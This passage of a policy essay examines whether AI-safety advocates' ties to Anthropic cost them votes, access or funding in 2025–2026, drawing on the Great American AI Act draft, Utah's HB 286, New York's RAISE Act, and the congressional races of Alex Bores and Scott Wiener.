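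Some people who care mainly about catastrophe also saw child safety as a way to advance their own goals. In posts published during the November fight, Transformer (2025) argued that laws to protect children could establish general requirements for transparency and auditing, which would also help with frontier risks. A sceptic might call this a bait and switch, though it is less underhand if the same audit serves both purposes. But an audit for harmful conversations with teenagers won't necessarily detect that a model can help design a virus.

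All of these reasons predate October 2025. The coalition had already used this message to defeat the moratorium 99 to 1, and few campaigns would drop a message that had just worked so well. The charge gave the coalition one more reason to keep it, because it is hard to accuse parents of speculative fear-mongering when they are describing what happened to their own child.

There is one sign that the coalition considered the accusation itself. In the week of Sacks's post, safety advocates were debating whether to offer Congress a deal. Anton Leicht and former White House adviser Dean Ball wanted them to accept broad preemption in return for federal rules on frontier AI, even if that meant abandoning their other allies. Shakeel Hashim replied in Transformer's *A deal not worth making* that this would "prove critics right" that AI safety people were conniving and "in bed with industry". The same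 issue reported Sacks's attack on Anthropic.

At least one influential writer, Hashim, thought in October that a deal would make the accusation look true, but he would have opposed the deal anyway. He argued that preemption couldn't get 50 votes in the Senate and would probably need 60, and that a movement known for betraying its partners would find none next time. He was also a journalist, not a campaigner, and no group is known to have turned down a deal because of what Sacks might say.

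During 2026 advocates partly shifted their emphasis back to dangerous models. Carson told CNBC that powerful AI had many benefits and many dangers and "you can't just release them into the wild with no government concern". If fear of Sacks had led him to avoid that subject, he was raising it again within a year. CNBC linked the growing interest in legislation to the attention attracted by new models, Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Fable.

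### The Great American AI Act

In early June 2026 Obernolte and Trahan offered the coalition a deal close to the one it had argued about in October, in a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. They later took the FRONTIER Act from this draft. In Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim called the draft the most serious AI safety bill so far.

The proposal would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests AI models, legal standing and $100 million a year. Frontier developers would have faced transparency rules like those in SB 53 and had to hire CAISI-licensed auditors, who would have judged whether a company was doing enough to prevent a catastrophe. Under Illinois's SB 315, which Hashim considered weaker, auditors check only whether a company follows its own safety plan.

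In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the "development" of AI models for three years, though they could still have regulated their "deployment". The line between the two isn't obvious. For example, a state law requiring companies to train chatbots to refuse sexual conversations with children would regulate how the chatbots are built, even though the harm happens when a child uses one. Hashim thought the clause could override some child-safety bills without an adequate federal replacement.

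ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI both came out against the draft. ARI went further and ran adverts against Trahan.

Leicht thought this was a mistake. His criticism in *The Flood* begins with the adverts, which he writes left out what the bill would do for safety and focused on preemption, linking it to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings. One ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children. In his account, the safety groups wanted to block early deals quickly because they expected better offers as the public became more worried about AI. He says they had also committed themselves to the broad alliance that beat the moratorium, most of whose members would never give up state laws for frontier safety.

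Leicht calls neither bet unreasonable, but he worries about what politicians will learn from the outcome. A member of Congress who cares about AI catastrophe but disagrees with unions or privacy groups on other things has now seen the leading safety group advertise against Trahan, who had offered much of what safety advocates had asked for. The next such member may decide to stay out of AI policy. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it was probably never going to pass.

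That last admission supports the other side's case. House Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and Republican leaders were sceptical too. If the bill was going to fail, the safety groups would have lost their allies and gained nothing by supporting it.

The groups had better reasons than that to object to the bill. The published text didn't require a company to follow its auditor's recommendations. One of Trahan's aides told Hashim that the final bill would, but the groups had to judge the text they had. The bill would also have stopped states from passing stronger laws on frontier AI for three years, and only states had passed such laws. SB 315 had just improved on SB 53. Losing three years of state legislation would be serious if AI advances as fast as the safety groups expect, but waiting for a better federal bill would also be risky at that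 speed.

On balance, ARI's decision to oppose the draft was defensible, but the adverts were not. ARI could have said that the audits were good but the preemption clause was too broad. Hashim had recommended almost this position in October, when he suggested federal rules on frontier AI in exchange for preemption on "just those issues". A narrower clause might have satisfied him. Trahan could not have learned from an advert about dead children that a narrower clause would have satisfied ARI. Sacks could also have called the advert fear-mongering with more justification than anything in Clark's essay.

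Even when the safety groups won, the alliance left their concerns about catastrophe in the background. In Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, published that April, Hashim described those concerns as "a very junior partner" in the movement against AI. He had seen Sanders talk about extinction when announcing a bill to halt new data centres, while his co-sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, used the word "existential" for deepfakes and electricity bills. Leicht had predicted in October that concerns about children and jobs would crowd out the rest, and by spring his prediction seemed right.

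ARI apparently now put loyalty to these allies ahead of agreement with AI companies. The industry had wanted preemption for more than a year, and Anthropic itself preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws. Carson also ran Public First Action, which Anthropic had funded. If the company's money decided ARI's positions, ARI would probably have at least looked for a compromise. However, Anthropic's view of the June draft isn't on record, so ARI's stance doesn't show that it defied its donor. The stance also wasn't a response to the charge, because ARI had committed itself to the alliance during the moratorium fight of 2025.

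By then, safety advocates were themselves using the word "capture", which had earlier been used against them. According to Leicht, prominent safety groups said that preemption in the June draft "demonstrated industry capture of the worst kind". They said this four months before Anthropic's own bill leaked. They may have picked up the word from Sacks or from the earlier debate about SB 1047. Their campaign had already expressed the idea in May 2025, when Encode and its allies warned that under the moratorium AI companies "would get exactly what they want".

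## Whether closeness to Anthropic cost votes, access or money

Being close to Anthropic could hurt an advocate with one audience and help with another. White House officials disliked the company's politics, while a voter in San Francisco might object only to its wealth. The harm would also vary, since an official might refuse a meeting, a legislator might change a vote, and a donor might stop giving.

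Closeness to Anthropic caused a loss of votes, access or money only if someone without that tie would have avoided the loss. The most useful comparisons are therefore people and bills that faced the same opposition with no visible tie to the company.

### The White House and Utah's HB 286

In early 2026 the White House intervened directly against a Republican legislator's state AI bill. Doug Fiefia, a former Google executive in the Utah House of Representatives, had introduced HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act. It would have required developers of the largest models to publish plans for safety and child protection, and would have protected employees who raised concerns. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the bill capped penalties at $1 million and advanced unanimously out of committee. Apart from the child-protection plans, it was close to SB 53.

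The administration answered with a one-sentence memo dated 12 February, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (White House, 2026), which called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to "the Administration's AI Agenda". Officials had also spent several weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and told him that no change would help, according to Model Republic's *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*. HB 286 eventually failed. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that the memo had set it back badly by the end of February, while narrower Utah bills on deepfakes and companion chatbots kept moving.

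The memo doesn't mention Anthropic, and there is no record of any opponent using the company as an argument against the bill. The memo is dated the day Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The gift probably had nothing to do with the memo, because officials were already trying to persuade Fiefia by then.

The White House's opposition came four months after Sacks's charge, but it has another known cause. The administration wanted to stop state AI laws in general, as it had shown in the preemption fight of late 2025. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), blamed Sacks personally, saying in an ARI statement that Sacks would "steamroll any law that gets in tech's way".

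Fiefia belonged to the president's party and his bill was mild, but the White House still gave him a flat refusal. This suggests that campaigners were unlikely to win over the White House just by avoiding Anthropic.

Anthropic itself was shut out only briefly. Trump called it an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company" in February 2026, but in September Amodei had a private dinner with him before attending his summit for AI executives, according to *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026). Ties to Anthropic may have been awkward in the spring, when the government was trying to cut the company off, but no safety group has reported losing a meeting over them.

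Lansing also quotes Anthropic's filing for its share sale, in which the company warned investors that its political activity could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings. This warning concerned Anthropic's own business and is weak evidence about its allies.

### Republicans outside the White House

No Republican sponsor is on record citing Anthropic as the reason for dropping a bill or refusing to work with a safety group.

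Many Republicans defended the Utah bill. Governor Spencer Cox argued in February that states should lead on AI policy, KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported. On 3 March, more than 50 Republican state legislators from 22 states asked Trump to ease the pressure on Utah and other states, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). The next day, an opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner, *Why is the White House trying to kill common-sense AI legislation* (2026), praised the bill for creating no new agency and no private right to sue. Fiefia won his June race for the state Senate after months of openly defying the administration, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported.

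Five months after the charge, many Republicans were still willing to support a law much like the one Sacks had blamed on Anthropic. But they were defending a colleague's bill and their own right to legislate, and nothing about HB 286 brought the company to mind. A Republican bill that Anthropic had publicly endorsed before the vote would be a harder test.

The clearest attack on a safety organisation for its closeness to Anthropic came in September 2026. Amodei had proposed that the leading labs slow down together and let outside evaluators work in their offices. He named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. Sacks, by then out of government, replied that people should "stop pretending METR is independent when it is intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The commentator Erick Erickson took up the argument in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory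 Capture* (2026), writing that the people who own Anthropic also pay for the movement that wants it regulated, and that their nonprofits would supply the experts for any new agency.

Erickson's column directly continues the October 2025 charge, and part of it is fair. An evaluator's reports are useful only if people trust it to publish bad news, so its ties to a lab's investors matter. But Erickson shows a network of shared funders and doesn't point to a METR report that went easy on Anthropic. He adds at the end that he asked Anthropic's Claude to connect the evidence and that it wrote nearly all of the column, which is at least a reason to check the column's claims.

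There is no sign yet that the attack hurt METR. According to Erickson, Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same arrangement within a day of Amodei's proposal, so Anthropic's biggest rival evidently didn't regard outside evaluators as Anthropic's agents. Conservative readers may trust METR less, but nobody has measured that.

### Democrats and the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, four months before Sacks made the charge, so the charge can't have changed any legislator's vote. By then, only Governor Hochul's decision remained. A New York governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the next session, and the bargaining that December was about those amendments.

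Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite of the bill, with text almost identical to SB 53, according to City & State (2025). Talks stalled at first because legislators couldn't accept so much weakening, but their leaders eventually got some of it reversed. She signed the bill on 19 December, eight days after Trump's executive order against state AI laws, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026).

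The compromise cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* correctly presents both terms as improvements on California's law.

*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul's approval message, in which she gave as her reason that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The bill's sponsors blamed technology lobbyists and venture capitalists, who they said had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken it. Both explanations may be right, and neither involves Anthropic. More than 150 New York parents had written to Hochul in support of the bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project (2025). There is no evidence that a link to Anthropic changed a vote or an amendment, and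 Hochul did not veto the bill.

Anthropic may still have hurt supporters of RAISE, though not in the way Sacks had in mind. When Hochul wanted a milder text, California had already enacted one that Anthropic endorsed and OpenAI said it could live with. A governor who wants to sign an AI safety law without a fight will naturally choose such a text. She might have done so even if Anthropic had said nothing, since California's enactment also helped. But insofar as the endorsement mattered, it worked against a stronger bill. Supporters could not have prevented this by keeping a public distance from Anthropic, because the pressure on RAISE came from the law the company preferred, whatever people thought of the company.

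OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the New York law after it was signed, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said that the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them".

### Funders and the $20 million gift

Anthropic's gift of 12 February 2026 made its link to the safety movement much easier to attack, because there was now a large sum to point at. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said Public First Action would work with politicians of either party who shared four priorities:

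- transparency rules for AI models
- a strong federal framework, with no preemption of state laws unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards
- export controls on AI chips
- targeted regulation of the nearest serious risks, such as AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks

The company denied that these policies were for its own benefit, saying they would bring more scrutiny to companies like itself. It also denied trying to hold back smaller developers. Both denials read like answers to Sacks, though the announcement doesn't mention him. The company said it gave because "vast resources" had gone to organisations on the other side. The largest of those was Leading the Future, a super PAC that planned to spend $125 million on the midterms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Its backers included OpenAI's president,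 Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz.

Closeness to Anthropic did not stop Public First Action from finding other funders. *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) reported that the group said at the end of June it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days. Anthropic had announced only $20 million in donations by then, so about three-quarters came from elsewhere. Most of those other donors are anonymous, and some may own shares in Anthropic or work there.

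Donors hadn't held back right after the charge either. Alex Bores announced his run for Congress the following week and raised $1.2 million on the first day, apparently a record for a House candidate. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* attributed this partly to wealthy people who care about AI safety, many of whom said they were giving the legal maximum. Bores had no known tie to Anthropic at the time, so his fundraising shows only that the charge didn't scare donors away from AI safety.

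If Hendrycks is right that some groups kept quiet about Anthropic because they feared for their funding, they thought breaking with the company would lose them more money than staying close to it.

Anthropic (2026) said in July that neither of its gifts could be used for elections, but the gifts could still free up other money for that purpose. For example, a group with $10 million from other donors might plan to spend half on education and half on elections. If a company then gives it $20 million for education alone, the group can move the $5 million it had planned for education to elections and still have more for education than before. Anthropic's gifts could therefore have helped candidates without paying for any adverts. Headlines called the candidates "Anthropic-backed" whether or not the gifts helped them.

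### Alex Bores in New York

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future, which objected to his record of regulating AI, had spent $1.1 million attacking him before Public First Action's Democratic arm put in its first $450,000 in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million supporting him by mid-June. The cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor, had also backed him.

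Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another member of the state assembly. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either. This was the closest the race came to an attack on the Anthropic link, and Lasher treated Anthropic and OpenAI alike. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, so voters who wanted AI regulation could choose either man.

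The vote shares below are partial counts from *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (Washington Examiner, 2026) and *Connie Chan concedes in congressional race to replace Pelosi* (Lopez, 2026). The spending figures come from *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) and *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026).

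| | Alex Bores | Scott Wiener |
|---|---|---|
| Contest | Democratic primary, New York's 12th district, June 2026 | General election, California's 11th district, November 2026 |
| Result | Lost to Micah Lasher, 35% to 39%, with 85% counted | Beat Connie Chan, 55.5% to 44.5%, with about 57% counted |
| Spending in support | $19 million from AI safety super PACs | At least $18 million |
| Spending on the other side | $8 million from Leading the Future against Bores; $10 million from Michael Bloomberg to support Lasher | $5 million behind Chan |
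| Opponent's view of AI | Co-sponsored the RAISE Act | Also wanted to rein in AI |

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives a lower figure, $21.3 million, for the two main AI networks' spending for and against Bores, probably because Rogelberg's $27 million includes other safety groups. On Rogelberg's figures, more than twice as much AI money went to supporting Bores as to opposing him, but Bloomberg's contribution made the two sides' totals nearly equal.

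Nathan Calvin of Encode thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin is an ally, though, and candidates for an open seat usually become better known as the vote approaches. WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* said it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt him.

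With a four-point gap, Bores's link to Anthropic could have lost him the seat if it moved about two voters in every hundred from him to Lasher. But $19 million of support could just as easily have moved as many towards him, and he wouldn't have had most of that money without the groups that Anthropic was funding.

### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener was running for the seat that Nancy Pelosi was giving up. KTVU's *Live 2026 election results* (2026) showed him leading Chan 41.3% to 28.6% in a partial count of the June primary. The two advanced to a November runoff.

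In October, Public First Action reportedly put another $3 million behind Scott Wiener. *AI-funded group backs Scott Wiener for Congress with stunning $3 million gift* (Zhou, 2026) described the group as "substantially funded by Anthropic" and noted that the sum might exceed everything Connie Chan's campaign had received. At a debate that week, Chan questioned Wiener's independence, and he replied that he had regulated AI (Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener, Connie Chan spar over AI at debate*). This is the best documented case of an election opponent using a legislator's connection to Anthropic against them.

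Chan's criticism came almost exactly a year after Sacks accused Wiener of working with Anthropic, but it had a different cause. Sacks thought the company was using Wiener to get more regulation, whereas Chan was responding to the company's money, which she presumably feared would make him go easier on the industry. Pho (2026) reported in *Scott Wiener and Connie Chan both want to rein in AI* that both candidates wanted to restrain AI but disagreed about how.

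Some voters were receptive to Chan's argument. The Phoenix Project, a progressive San Francisco group hostile to Wiener, cites a poll in *The Astroturf Network's Choice* in which only 6% of California voters had a very favourable opinion of the big technology companies and a quarter had a very unfavourable one. The group blamed Wiener's technology donors for polls that showed a close race, though it was writing about local "tech moguls" in general. Nationally, too, Anthropic's views on safety make little difference to people who want corporate money out of elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) groups Anthropic with OpenAI in "Big AI", whose companies and backers had given more than $180 million to political groups.

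Wiener won the seat, so any votes he lost over his link to Anthropic didn't change the outcome. Chan conceded the day after the vote, and Waldron (2026), in *Maps*, confirmed the result once officials had counted more than 99% of the ballots.

Comparing the two rounds doesn't show whether Wiener lost votes over closeness to Anthropic. On the partial counts, Wiener gained about 14 points between June and November and Chan gained about 16. That two-point difference isn't evidence of an Anthropic effect, because both counts are incomplete and the two electorates were different. Chan also had other advantages. About half of the voters who had backed neither of them in June had chosen Saikat Chakrabarti, who ran to Wiener's left and whose supporters had their own reasons to prefer Chan, and Pelosi had endorsed her.

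### Why these races can't isolate the link

A voter who saw more adverts for Bores because of Public First Action might also have heard that an AI company was behind them, so the final vote combines the effect of the adverts with the effect of Anthropic's name. To separate the two, a pollster could show the same advert to two random groups of voters and tell only one group who funded it. Nobody has published such a test for either race.

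The groups also chose whom to help. Public First Action spent heavily on Bores because Leading the Future was attacking him, so its money went to a candidate already in trouble. Comparing him with candidates who got no help would make the spending look harmful even if it helped him.

Neither election was a vote on AI. Lasher was the favourite and the retiring congressman's protégé. Zhou and Gilman attribute Wiener's win to his experience and head start as well as money. AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters in a Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cites, so few people were likely to choose a member of Congress based on which AI company had backed the candidate.

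### What Anthropic's support was worth

Opponents of AI bills usually argue that companies can't comply or will leave the state. A frontier lab's endorsement is better evidence against this than a campaigner's assurance, because the lab would lose money if it had underestimated the cost of complying.

That answer applies only to a bill Anthropic has endorsed. Hochul complained that RAISE was too vague, the kind of objection a developer could have helped to address, but there is no record of Anthropic backing the bill before she rewrote it.

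The value of the money is easier to see. Safety groups had spent nearly $28 million on 2026 elections by late June, against $22 million from groups that wanted lighter regulation, according to Rogelberg. Leading the Future had raised over $100 million, so without donors on the other side, a legislator who wrote an AI bill could have expected to face that money alone. Bores had warned that such spending would deter other lawmakers. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both sides were mainly sending signals to politicians. Leading the Future wanted them to know it would target people who regulated AI without the industry's input, and Public First Action wanted them to know they would have support.

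After the New York primary, the industry became more careful. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending went to contested general election races, and that Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. The experts he interviewed thought the networks had noticed how unpopular AI was. Public First Action's willingness to match attacks may have contributed, but anger about data centres and jobs is probably the bigger reason.

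Kovacevich also made the strongest argument that Anthropic was a liability. He said that Leading the Future was a direct response to the company's work on AI laws, and that the spending war might not have happened "absent Anthropic". If he was right, Anthropic's money only offset damage the company had caused.

The timing is consistent with Anthropic having provoked Leading the Future, but it is weak evidence. The super PAC launched in August 2025, after Anthropic had lobbied against the moratorium but before it endorsed SB 53. The Senate had just voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, which Andreessen Horowitz and its allies had wanted, and that was reason enough to start a super PAC. They also had a model in Fairshake, the super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry had spent heavily in the 2024 elections. One of Fairshake's strategists, Josh Vlasto, went on to lead the new group.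 Anthropic may have made Andreessen Horowitz and its allies angrier, but they would probably have spent the money anyway.

### How much distance would have helped

SB 1047, which Anthropic never endorsed, gives some idea of what would have happened without a link to Anthropic. Critics of AI regulation were already making the capture accusation in 2024, and Sacks directed it at Anthropic by name in 2025. Had Anthropic stayed out of SB 53, he could have blamed effective altruism or its donors, as Krishnan did the same week Sacks made his charge.

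The fate of the bills doesn't suggest that Anthropic's support was poisonous either.

| Bill | Anthropic's public position before the decision | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Asked for changes and did not endorse it | Newsom vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Endorsed it | Newsom signed it |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | No record of an endorsement | Hochul signed it in a weaker form |
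| HB 286, Utah, 2026 | No record of an endorsement | It failed after the White House opposed it |

The only bill that Anthropic had clearly endorsed did best, but it was also much milder than SB 1047 or the original RAISE Act. Newsom signed it two weeks before Sacks posted, so it can't show how much Anthropic's endorsement helped afterwards. Illinois provides better evidence, because Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in passing a stronger law there in 2026. But an attack from a Republican White House is easier to withstand in a Democratic state, and there has been no similar test in Republican-led Utah.

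Anthropic's critics fared no better than its allies. Sacks attacked Humans First even though the group asked politicians to refuse Anthropic's money. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Erickson treated the resignation as part of the company's campaign, partly because Coxon had held a scholarship from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation and groups with money from Jaan Tallinn's fund had shared his post. If publicly quitting Anthropic did not convince Erickson that Coxon was independent of it, a nonprofit would gain little by declining to praise the company.

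To avoid that version of the charge, a safety group would also have to refuse money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, who are among the field's largest donors. Encode takes no corporate money, but OpenAI still subpoenaed it about its funders.

Distance from Anthropic's money would have helped most against critics like Chan, who objected to the money itself. Even then, she could have mentioned Wiener's other technology donors. Wiener also could not have returned Public First Action's $3 million, because a group that spends independently doesn't give the money to the candidate or need his permission. He could have publicly asked the group to stop, which would have given him a better answer in the debate but risked losing $3 million of support three weeks before the election.
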